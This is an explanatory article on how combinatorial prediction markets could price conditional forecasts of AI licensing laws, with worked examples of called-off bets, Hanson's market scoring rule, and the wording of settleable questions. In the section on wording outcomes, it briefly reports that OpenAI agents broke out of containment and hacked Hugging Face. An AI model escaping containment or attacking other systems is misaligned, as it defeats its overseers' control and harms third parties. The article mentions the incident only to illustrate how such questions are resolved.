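# Conditional Forecasts of AI Policy Effects from Combinatorial Prediction Markets

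## What a conditional forecast of an AI policy is

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that some other event occurs. In AI policy, the other event is usually the adoption of a rule, and the outcome is often a harm the rule is meant to prevent. Suppose legislators are considering a law that requires companies to get a licence before training very large AI models. Past data are little help in judging whether the law would make a major AI accident less likely, because no such law has been in place for long and major accidents are rare. But people with relevant knowledge have opinions on the question, and a market can collect those opinions by letting people bet on them.

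In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so observers can read a contract's price as the event's probability. A combinatorial market holds probabilities for many questions at once and takes bets on combinations of them, such as "the licensing law passes and a major accident follows". Observers can use these prices to calculate the chance of an accident if the law passes and the chance if it doesn't. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed the main ideas between 1996 and 2003.

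### Compute thresholds and licensing in late 2026

A compute threshold is a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It appeals to legislators because a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do. Licensing requires developers to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing a model. A law can combine the two by using the threshold to determine which models need a licence.

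Existing laws in Europe and the United States that set compute thresholds do not require developers to get a licence. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It mostly requires disclosure. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists publishing safety protocols and reporting the most critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26. Both state laws add a revenue test for "large" developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, while a federal draft of June 2026 would have applied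 a $50 million revenue test to every developer it covered.

The United States has no federal licensing statute for AI, and the White House has so far favoured voluntary measures. Shortly before the June draft appeared, Roll Call reported an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A further order and an industry accord followed on 29 September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) noted that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord nonbinding. Under the accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White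 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Congress has stronger proposals before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills at the start of December, each of which would give the government power to block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a licensing bill in the full sense, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
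- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July text covered any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

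Hashim and colleagues add that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, forecasters should expect the bill to change less than its text suggests.

### From a price to a probability

The example below uses made-up numbers for three yes/no events. W is the event that a serious AI incident happens by the end of 2027. T is the event that a US law requiring licenses above a compute threshold is in force by the end of 2028. H is the event that AI causes major harm in 2029–2031.

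Suppose a contract that pays $1 if H happens sells for 14.4 cents. A trader who puts the chance of H at 0.30 thinks the contract is worth 30 cents and should buy, while one who puts it at 0.05 should sell. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) says that people buy below their own probability and sell above it, and that observers take the resulting price as the traders' collective belief. In this example, that belief is a probability of 0.144.

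This reading is approximate, partly because cautious traders stake less than their beliefs would justify. Hanson concedes in *Futarchy* that the prices of long shots are biased when trading is costly. A contract on 2031 also ties up the buyer's money for years, which pulls its price below what buyers believe unless the market pays interest. Markets have still done well on ordinary questions. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, cites a comparison in which the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small election market, came closer than opinion polls in 451 of 596 cases, and another in which markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales in 6 of 8. Those were plain forecasts of events that settled fairly soon, so they are little evidence of how well markets forecast rare accidents several years away, and no evidence of how well they make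 forecasts that depend on a policy.

A market needs at least two people who disagree. To get an honest number out of one person, a sponsor can use a scoring rule, a formula that fixes the person's reward from the probability reported and what then happens. The rule is *proper* if an honest report gives the highest expected reward. The quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, is the usual example. For a yes/no question its simplest form takes twice the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, then subtracts the sum of the squares of the two reported probabilities. Here is how it treats someone who truly believes that H has a 0.30 chance:

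| Reported chance of H | Score if H happens | Score if H does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.62 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 (honest) | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Shading the report in either direction lowers the forecaster's average payoff by 0.08. Under the more obvious rule, which pays the probability given to whatever happened, the honest report earns 0.58 on average and a report of zero earns 0.70, so the forecaster does best by pretending to be certain.

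### The called-off bet

The conditional probability of H given T is the chance of H among only the futures in which T happens. The formula is P(H given T) = P(H and T) / P(T). In the invented example, the probability that the law passes is 0.20, and the probability that it passes and the harm follows is 0.04. Dividing 0.04 by 0.20 gives 0.20, so a major harm event occurs in one in five of the futures where the law passes.

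A called-off bet puts a price on this quantity. The bettor pays a stake now and gets it back if the condition fails. With a stake of 20 cents on H, conditional on T, there are three cases:

| What happens | Bettor receives | Net result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law is in force and the harm occurs | $1.00 | +$0.80 | 0.04 |
| The law is in force and the harm does not occur | nothing | −$0.20 | 0.16 |
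| The law is not in force | $0.20, the stake | $0 | 0.80 |

The expected gain is 0.04 × 0.80 − 0.16 × 0.20, which is zero, so 20 cents is the fair price. In general, a fair stake x equals what the bettor expects to get back, which is $1 with probability P(H and T) plus x with probability 1 − P(T). Solving for x gives P(H and T) / P(T), the conditional probability. Because the stake is returned if the law does not pass, a bettor who is sure of P(H given T) but has no idea whether Congress will act can bet on the first without taking any risk on the second.

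A market can also build the bet from ordinary contracts, without refunds. In *Policy Markets*, a web page dated 25 April 1996, Hanson did this for the question of whether the United States would go to war if voters re-elected Bill Clinton. He imagined four contracts, one for each combination of Clinton or not and war or not, each paying $1 if its combination occurred and nothing otherwise. The price of "Clinton and war", divided by the combined price of the two Clinton contracts, is the probability of war given Clinton. In the licensing example, a trader would exchange 0.20 of a contract that pays $1 if T for one contract that pays $1 if H and T. If the law fails, both are worthless, so the trader loses nothing by the swap.

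### Why separate markets are not enough

Suppose instead that an exchange runs only two markets, one on H and one on T, with prices of 14.4 cents and 20 cents. These prices are compatible with almost any link between the law and the harm. If the harm occurs only in futures with the law, P(H given T) is 0.144 / 0.20 = 0.72 and P(H given not T) is zero. If the law and the harm never occur together, P(H given T) is zero and P(H given not T) is 0.144 / 0.80 = 0.18. More trading in the two markets would not narrow this range, since neither contract pays out on the combination.

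The missing information is the joint distribution: a list of probabilities, one for each full combination of answers to all the questions. Three yes/no questions have eight combinations, and in the invented example they carry these probabilities:

| W: serious incident by end-2027 | T: licensing law by end-2028 | H: major harm in 2029–2031 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.036 |
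| yes | yes | no | 0.084 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.032 |
| yes | no | no | 0.048 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.004 |
| no | yes | no | 0.076 |
| no | no | yes | 0.072 |
| no | no | no | 0.648 |

Any probability involving these three events can be found by adding rows, and a conditional probability also requires dividing one sum by another. The rows with T add up to 0.20, and those with both T and H add up to 0.036 + 0.004 = 0.04, so the probability of harm given the law is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20. Without the law, it is (0.032 + 0.072) / 0.80 = 0.13. The same rows also give the probability that a licensing law follows if an incident happens by 2027, which is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60.

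An exchange could skip the full list and open called-off bets only for the pairs it needs, which works for one policy and one outcome. But twenty policies and twenty outcomes would take 800 markets, one with and one without the policy for each pair, and each would have to attract its own traders. Conditions on two events would need even more. The prices could also contradict one another. In the example, 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.13 must equal the plain price of H, 0.144, and only alert traders would correct a mismatch between separate markets. Prices that all come from one joint distribution are automatically consistent.

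The list of outcomes quickly becomes hard to manage because every added yes/no question doubles it, so N questions need 2^N entries. In Chen and colleagues' example of a US presidential election, a market on which of two parties wins each of the fifty states has 2^50 outcomes, over a quadrillion. The advantage of such a market is that a trader could bet that one candidate carries both Ohio and Florida, which isn't possible in a market on the national winner.

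### Hanson's proposal

Hanson's 2003 design aimed to collect a whole joint distribution from a crowd, starting from the weaknesses of two existing tools, scoring rules and markets. Scoring rules work for a single expert, but several experts give several answers, which are hard to merge. Hanson cites a mathematical result that any merging method satisfying any two of three reasonable-looking conditions must copy one expert and ignore the rest. Markets merge opinions easily because traders see the price and respond to each other, but they fail when few people trade, and someone who alone knows something about an event finds nobody to bet with.

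Hanson's answer was to let people take turns using a shared scoring rule. The system always displays a current forecast. Anyone may change any part of it, and whoever does so receives the score for the new forecast and pays the score for the one it replaced. With one participant this is a scoring rule, but with many it behaves like a market in which a program, called the market maker, always quotes a price and takes the other side of every bet. The best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). A sponsor covers the cost, so participants can expect to profit from what they know even when no one else wants to trade. Hanson wanted people to be able to bet on any event they could define from the basic questions. These bets would include what he called decision-contingent estimates, such as the chance of war if a given person becomes president or a patient's lifespan under a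 given treatment.

That last purpose predates the 2003 design. Hanson's *My Best Idea* (2026) dates it to the 1996 web page and describes it as a combination of the familiar ideas that speculative markets are good at pooling information and that information is most valuable when it bears on a specific decision. Hanson had been writing about betting markets since about 1988, at first on topics in the news. While studying decision theory at Caltech in the mid-1990s, he concluded that the most valuable markets would forecast outcomes for each option in a decision. His slides, *Conditional Markets*, pair decisions such as moving troops or dismissing a chief executive with outcomes such as war deaths and the share price, and recommend comparing the two conditional prices.

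In the modest form of the proposal, officials look at the prices and then decide as they see fit. In the ambitious form, which Hanson calls futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposed policy would become law whenever betting market prices clearly indicated that it would raise that measure. For an AI licensing law, advisers would show legislators the price of H given T beside the price of H given no T. Under futarchy, a comparison of that kind would determine whether the law passed.

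### The quantity that policy needs

A legislator wants to know the policy effect, which is the difference in an outcome's probability between imposing a policy and withholding it, with everything that came before held the same. The gap between two conditional prices is a different quantity, and in the invented example the two have opposite signs. Assume that the licensing law causes the differences shown in the table above. It then cuts the chance of later harm from 0.40 to 0.30 if a serious incident has happened by 2027, and from 0.10 to 0.05 if none has. Yet the conditional forecast of harm is 0.20 with the law and 0.13 without it, because an early incident makes both the law and later harm more likely. A legislator who mistook this gap for the policy effect would conclude that the law increases harm and vote against it.

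Both prices are correct as conditional probabilities, and every bet at those prices is fair. Hanson's 1996 page moved quickly from conditional probabilities to the effect of a decision, treating the gap between two conditional prices as directly relevant to whether voters should re-elect Clinton. His later post *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* says he discussed part of the problem, "decision selection bias", in a talk in October 1999. After the market sets its conditional prices, new information may come out and sway the decision. He considers this flaw minor, as the title indicates, but in the licensing example it reverses the answer, because an incident in 2027 is the sort of news that would move Congress.

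## Turning AI policies and their outcomes into questions that can be settled

A called-off bet on a licensing law needs a judge who can say, on a fixed date, whether the law exists and whether the specified harm occurred. Traders price what the question's rules literally cover, even if the legislators who read the price have something else in mind. So the market's sponsor has to settle the wording before anyone trades.

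### Writing a policy as a condition

"Will the United States license frontier AI?" is too vague to bet on, because two honest judges could disagree about the answer. A usable version of T, the licensing law in the invented example, might read: "On 31 December 2028, a federal statute is in force under which nobody may release an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations without a federal agency's prior approval." Every detail in that sentence rules out some plausible future:

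| Detail | What T requires | A case that T leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | A federal statute | California passes an identical law |
| Date | In force at the end of 2028 | Congress passes the law in 2028, but it takes effect in 2029 |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations | Congress licenses only models above 10^27 operations |
| Enforcement | An agency's approval before release | Developers must notify an agency and may then go ahead |
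| Exemptions | None | Congress exempts companies with revenue under $500 million |

The date is a problem for the bills now before Congress. If a licensing law with the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay were signed in July 2027, it would take effect in January 2029. A question about whether Congress passes a law by the end of 2028 would settle as yes, but T would settle as no.

The word "licensing" causes more trouble. Here are two reasonable definitions:

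- **Narrow:** a developer needs a regulator's approval before releasing a model.
- **Broad:** a regulator has the legal power to stop a release.

The MONITOR Act meets both the broad and narrow definitions. The SAFE AI Act meets only the broad one, because a developer could apparently go ahead unless the Commerce Secretary stepped in. If Congress passed only the SAFE AI Act, conditional bets under the broad wording would stand, and those under the narrow wording would be refunded. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, is harder to classify. LegiPlex's summary of a draft describes a new state office that would have reviewed developers' annual certification reports and published summaries of its findings. Some people would call this regulatory supervision licensing, but the summary doesn't mention any need for the office's approval.

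Enforcement also varies in strength. Under SB 53, the California disclosure law, the state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. A federal licensing law with the same maximum fine would satisfy T, although a company with billions in revenue might prefer paying the fine to complying.

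Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on which operations are counted. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, explains that California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations in the first run and 0.3 × 10^26 in reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds California's threshold of 10^26, but the model would fall below it if only the first run counted.

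### Thresholds that catch few models

A compute threshold can be in force and still apply to few models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread. One commenter there pointed out that, since Kaplan wrote only "most", Anthropic's largest models could still be above 10^26.

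The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, anticipated this problem when SB 53 became law, noting that efficiency gains could let developers build more capable and riskier models below the 10^26 threshold. It pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek already fell below the threshold, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

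Suppose Congress passes the law in T, and by 2029 developers can train leading models with half the threshold amount. T settles as yes, but the agency receives hardly any applications and the law has little chance to prevent anything. The price of H given T covers both this future and those in which the law restrains many developers. A legislator would want to know whether traders think licensing doesn't work or expect few models to need a licence, but a price close to the no-law price could mean either.

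One remedy is to add one yes/no question to the combinatorial market, such as whether at least five models need a federal licence in 2029. Observers could then compare the chance of harm under a law that applies to many models with the chance under a law that applies to few. But each condition becomes less likely, so traders get their stakes back more often.

SB 53 adds another complication because it regulates developers as well as models. The National Law Review explains that a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, at least one model above 10^26 operations, and that the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. But a developer's duty to publish a transparency report applies when it deploys a frontier model, so a company could be subject to the law and owe no report for most of its releases.

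The threshold can also change while a market is open. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a report on whether to change SB 53's definitions, due by 1 January 2027 and every year after. A question about "California's threshold" has to specify whether it means the present number or whatever number replaces it. Under the statute, reproduced in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the reviewers must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. The judges who settle a prediction market also need to be able to verify this. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, so a market that relied on such estimates could have put some models on the wrong side of the threshold.

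### Wording the outcomes

Counting deaths and damage looks easier than deciding when AI caused them. SB 53 uses both to define catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis gives as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares two similar questions that both set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion. The one from a public forecasting site asks about an event caused by an AI malfunction before 2032, and measures damage in 2021 dollars. The researchers' own version runs to 2050, allows a one-year period for the damage, and excludes incidents that later analysis blames entirely on human error or malice.

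Suppose thieves steal $2 billion using an AI tool that works exactly as designed. The public site's question settles as no because nothing malfunctioned. Under the researchers' wording, the answer depends on whether investigators blame the tool for part of the loss.

Official definitions don't remove the need for judgement. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. If W, the serious incident in the invented example, depended on reports under SB 53, the hack would not count, though a panel of judges working from news coverage might well have counted it.

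Reporting laws are another reason to be wary of official reports. California, New York and Illinois all have frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A law that makes companies report incidents will tend to increase the number of known incidents, even if it prevents some. A market on reported incidents could therefore make a licensing law look harmful when it had only made incidents more visible. Deaths are a better measure because most would come to light even without the law, unlike near misses.

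Other outcomes concern a policy's drawbacks. Legislators may want to know whether licensing would slow American developers, which requires a measure of capability. Candidates include the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use pretraining loss to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Loss could therefore show no slowdown, or no progress, while the models people use changed a great deal. Companies also rarely publish it.

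Delays in release are hard to settle for a different reason. A delay is measured from the date on which the company would have released the model without the law, which nobody can observe. A question writer can instead ask about something visible, such as whether any of six named companies releases a model abroad at least 90 days before releasing it in the United States, but that would miss a company that held the model back everywhere.

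"Activity moving abroad" has too many possible meanings to settle as one question. A company could move its headquarters, its researchers or its data centres, or it could stay put and rent foreign computers for one training run. Training runs are closest to what a licensing law regulates, but their location is often private. Spending on foreign data centres would be easier to settle because it appears in some company accounts, though a company might build abroad for cheap electricity rather than because of the law. Asking two or three of these questions is probably better than relying on one.

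### The invented example, with its wording fixed

Here are definitions for all three events. A panel of judges, chosen before trading opens, would settle them from public records.

- **W:** by the end of 2027, the actions of an AI system cause at least five deaths or $100 million in damage in a single event.
- **T:** a federal licensing law, worded as above, is in force on 31 December 2028.
- **H:** in 2029–2031, the actions of an AI system cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single event.

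The earlier table gave probabilities for looser versions of these events. Changing the wording of a question changes its probability, so the example needs new numbers, which are also invented and replace the old ones. The chance of W is 0.3. The chance of T is 0.5 if W happens and 0.1 if it doesn't. The chance of H is 0.40 with both W and T, 0.50 with W but no law, 0.08 with the law but no W, and 0.10 with neither. Multiplying along each path gives the joint distribution:

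| W | T | H | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.40 | 0.06 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.60 | 0.09 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.50 | 0.075 |
| yes | no | no | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.50 | 0.075 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.08 | 0.0056 |
| no | yes | no | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.92 | 0.0644 |
| no | no | yes | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.10 | 0.063 |
| no | no | no | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.90 | 0.567 |

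The rows with T add up to 0.22 and the rows with H to 0.2036. The conditional forecast of harm is 0.0656 / 0.22 = 0.298 with the law and 0.138 / 0.78 = 0.177 without it. As before, the law is associated with more harm, although it lowers the chance of harm whether or not there was an early incident.

### Near-term indicators and conditional trees

H may not settle until 2032, too late to inform a legislator who votes in 2028. The problem is worse for more distant outcomes. Many people who worry about AI care most about human extinction, and nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. A market can instead cover nearer events that should change people's minds about the distant one. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a question about the average global temperature in 2040, which would help someone forecast whether climate change will kill or displace two billion people by 2100.

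Their method for finding such events is the conditional tree, a simple diagram in which each event changes the probability of a final outcome. An interviewer builds one with an expert in about an hour:

1. The expert gives a probability for the final outcome.
2. The expert thinks of events that are at least 10% likely by some early date, such as 2030, and would raise that probability a lot.
3. The expert picks the best of these, makes it more concrete, and gives a new probability for the final outcome if it happens.
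4. The expert then assumes that it has happened and repeats the exercise for a later date.

A tree for H would start at 0.20. If W happens, the probability rises to 0.45. If the law then follows, the probability falls to 0.40.

Experts' ideas usually need more work before anyone can bet on them. For "major progress in interpretability by 2030", a question writer has to decide what would count as major. For a worry about AI systems taking away people's rights, the researchers listed specific triggers, such as AI systems keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. They also loosened some conditions to keep events from being almost certain or almost impossible, because forecasters learn little from the answers to such questions.

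### How much an indicator is worth

Value of information measures how much a forecaster expects to learn about a final outcome U from the answer to a nearer question c. McCaslin and colleagues define it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes/no outcome whose probability moves from p to q, the divergence is

D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

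The value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers:

VOI(c) = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U))

The result is the forecaster's expected gain under a logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The maximum expected gain comes from learning U itself and equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is now P(U). Dividing the result by this maximum gives a percentage that can be compared across people who start from different probabilities.

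In the invented example, U is H and the maximum is 0.505. The third row below adds a made-up event that is very unlikely but would make harm almost certain.

| Indicator | Its probability | Chance of H if yes | Chance of H if no | VOI | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, the early incident | 0.30 | 0.450 | 0.098 | 0.074 | 14.7% |
| T, the licensing law | 0.22 | 0.298 | 0.177 | 0.007 | 1.4% |
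| An alarming event | 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.197 | 0.011 | 2.3% |

The alarming event would change a forecaster's mind far more than W would, but a question about it is worth less because the event will probably never happen. T scores lowest, even though the law reduces harm. Value of information measures how much people learn from an event, so it is useful for choosing indicators, but a sponsor who used it to choose which policies to ask about could drop one that works.

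### The Forecasting Research Institute study

McCaslin and colleagues tried the method between May 2022 and October 2023. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments. The final outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, which they defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Each interviewee could win $1,000 for producing one of the most valuable questions.

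The interviews led to 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used their answers, along with rankings from colleagues standing in for the experts, to make a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. For comparison, they also rated ten AI questions that had drawn many users on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. These are some of the average scores, as shares of the maximum:

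| Question | Origin | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic rights | Interviews | 3.55% |
| AI companies succeed at aligning superintelligence | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| Governments restrict compute | Forecasting sites | 0.13% |
| A language model wins at chess | Forecasting sites | 0.00% |

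Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten from the sites. Among questions that settle by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites (p = 0.025). Among questions that settle later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison favours the interview questions in a way the ratios don't show. Most of these questions had passed a screening by the same superforecasters who later rated them, while the others were chosen because they were popular. The screening didn't predict the later scores well, which reduces this concern. Also, few people who write questions for forecasting sites are trying to find an indicator of extinction. A fairer summary is that asking experts for indicators produces better ones than taking popular questions, which is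 useful to know but not very surprising.

The averages are also sensitive to individual respondents. One very high rating could lift a question to the top, and for every question at least one person expected to learn little or nothing from it. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the 11 experts who rated questions put it at 16.8%. The question that the experts found most informative, whether anyone will have built an aligned general AI by 2070, ranked seventh among the superforecasters. The ratings measure how much people expect to change their minds. The first questions settle in 2030, when the researchers can start to check whether people's minds change as much as they expected.

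Conditional forecasts were hard even for skilled forecasters. Their first answers often implied that extinction and the indicator occurring together was more likely than extinction itself. For example, someone who gives extinction a 0.25% chance, an indicator 10%, and extinction given the indicator 5% has implied a 0.5% chance of both. The survey software flagged such errors and prompted forecasters to revise them, whereas a combinatorial market would rule them out. The researchers built something similar by hand when they asked the superforecasters to rate all 16 combinations of answers to four questions. They didn't ask the experts because the task took so much work.

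A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked the Forecasting Research Institute why experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely after a warning shot as without one, when such a shock might push governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that the warning shot in their questions involved AI systems taking away people's rights. In another of its projects, the warning shots killed many people or caused great damage, and the worried participants, many of them the same people, thought such an event would lower the risk.

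## The automated market maker and its subsidy

Even a well-worded question needs people willing to bet on both sides. Suppose a trader thinks the market's chance of H given T (major harm with the licensing law in force) is too high. In an ordinary market, the trader has to find someone who thinks it is too low and wants to bet on the same contract at about the same time. Such a person is easy to find for a presidential election, but may not exist for a contract about a law that Congress hasn't passed and accidents that may happen in 2029–2031.

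### Why buyers and sellers rarely meet

Most exchanges use an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell a contract at stated prices, and match compatible offers. Hanson pointed out in 2003 that leaving an offer in the book is risky. If a serious AI incident becomes public overnight, the first person to read the news can accept yesterday's offers before their owners withdraw them. People therefore post offers mainly in a few popular contracts, where they expect a quick match. Combinations spread traders across even more contracts. The questions W, T and H have eight combinations of answers, and a trader could want to bet on any set of them, which makes 256 possible events.

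Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, add that an order reveals some of what the trader knows, and that in a thin market anyone is unlikely to accept it. They describe a "chicken and egg" problem in which people stay away because there are few others to trade with.

Even two people who meet may have no good reason to bet. Unless one of them wants insurance against a risk, each can gain only what the other loses. A careful trader who sees an eager seller of H given T should therefore wonder what the seller knows. Under the "no-trade theorem" in economics, fully rational speculators would refuse every bet with each other. People bet anyway, often for fun, so the money goes to subjects they enjoy betting on.

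An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026), by the head of a company that sells AI forecasts, covers the two largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, through early March 2026. About 90% of the money traded on Kalshi was on sports. On Polymarket, over 80% was on sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. Markets on policy outcomes attracted $1.42 billion across 1,710 questions, but nearly half of that was on three of them: a government shutdown, Judy Shelton's nomination to chair the Federal Reserve, and a TikTok ban. AI markets had drawn about $25 million, mostly on which company would have the top model on a given date. Kalshi's weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which opened in 2021, had an obvious public use but averaged only $8,000 each.

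A sponsor can improve traders' odds by adding money for them to win. In Hanson's design, the money goes through the market maker, which on average loses to people who know more than its prices reflect. Chen and Pennock treat that loss as the cost of gathering information. The sponsor needs to know how large the loss can get, because a badly designed market maker that accepts every bet could lose an unlimited amount.

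### How the market maker sets its prices

The usual design is the LMSR, Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. Take a list of N outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. In the invented example these are the eight rows of the joint distribution. For each outcome i the program sells a contract that pays $1 if i happens, and q_i is the number it has sold so far. The program keeps track of one quantity, the cost function:

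C(q) = b × ln(e^(q_1/b) + e^(q_2/b) + … + e^(q_N/b))

A trade changes the numbers sold from q to some new q′, and the trader pays C(q′) − C(q). If the result is negative, the program pays the trader. The current price of a contract is the cost of buying a tiny amount of it, which is the slope of C in that direction:

p_i = e^(q_i/b) / (e^(q_1/b) + … + e^(q_N/b))

These prices are always positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. Buying one contract raises its price and lowers all the others. To bet on H, a trader buys the same number of contracts in each of the four rows where H happens, and the price of H is the sum of those four rows' prices.

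The number b is the liquidity parameter, which sets how far a trade of a given size moves the price. Suppose b is $10,000 and the "yes" price on a yes/no question is 50 cents. Buying 4,000 "yes" contracts costs $2,199, or about 55 cents each, and raises the price to 59.9 cents. If b were $1,000, buying 400 contracts would move the price as far.

A little algebra turns this into a rule about probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the price formula gives ln p_i = (q_i − C) / b, which rearranges to q_i = C + b × ln p_i. If outcome i happens, a trader's profit is the number of i contracts bought minus the amount paid:

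profit = (q_i′ − q_i) − (C′ − C) = b × ln(p_i′ / p_i)

A trader's profit is b × log(new/old), where "old" and "new" are the market probabilities of the actual outcome before and after the trade. A trader who raised that probability makes money, and one who lowered it loses. This is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to changes in a shared forecast. The rule is proper, so a trader who trades once and cares only about average profit does best by moving the market to exactly what he or she believes. Traders can make an edit, which means choosing a new value for a market probability, and the program works out which contracts to buy.

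Chen and Pennock (2010) warn in *Designing Markets for Prediction* that a trader who can trade more than once may do better by bluffing. The trader first pushes the price the wrong way, waits for others to follow, and then makes a larger profit by correcting it.

### What the sponsor can lose

The profit formula also limits the sponsor's loss. Suppose the outcome that eventually happens starts at 0.1. Alice raises it to 0.2 and Bob raises it to 0.4. Alice earns b × ln 2 and so does Bob, and together they earn b × ln 4, which is what one person would have earned by going from 0.1 to 0.4 directly. However many people trade, and however often they reverse each other, the middle steps cancel and leave

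total paid to traders = b × ln(final p_i / starting p_i)

The final probability can't exceed 1, so the sponsor never loses more than b × ln(1 / starting p_i). If all N outcomes start equally likely, the limit is b × ln N whichever outcome occurs. For n yes/no questions, which have 2^n joint outcomes, this limit is n × b × ln 2. If trading lowers the probability of the outcome that occurs, the sponsor makes money.

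With b at $10,000, the limit on the sponsor's loss is $20,794 for the eight combinations of W, T and H. For 20 yes/no questions, which have over a million combinations, it is about $138,600. Twenty separate yes/no markets with the same b would have the same total limit, at $6,931 each. Offering the combinations doesn't raise the limit, because anyone who knows the answers to all 20 questions also knows which combination is correct. However, updating prices over so many combinations can take an impractical amount of computing.

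A sponsor rarely wants to start with equal probabilities. Doing so would put the licensing law's chance at 0.5, and the first trader to arrive could earn money by telling everyone what they already know. In the example, moving the market from equal probabilities to the joint distribution would earn that trader $6,038 on average. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that the sponsor minimises its expected cost by starting from its own beliefs. The highest expected cost is then b times the entropy of those beliefs, a measure of how uncertain they are. The saving comes with a larger worst case:

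| Starting probabilities | Expected cost if the joint distribution is right and traders end up certain | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, 0.125 each | $20,794 | $20,794 |
| The example's joint distribution | $14,756 | $51,850 |

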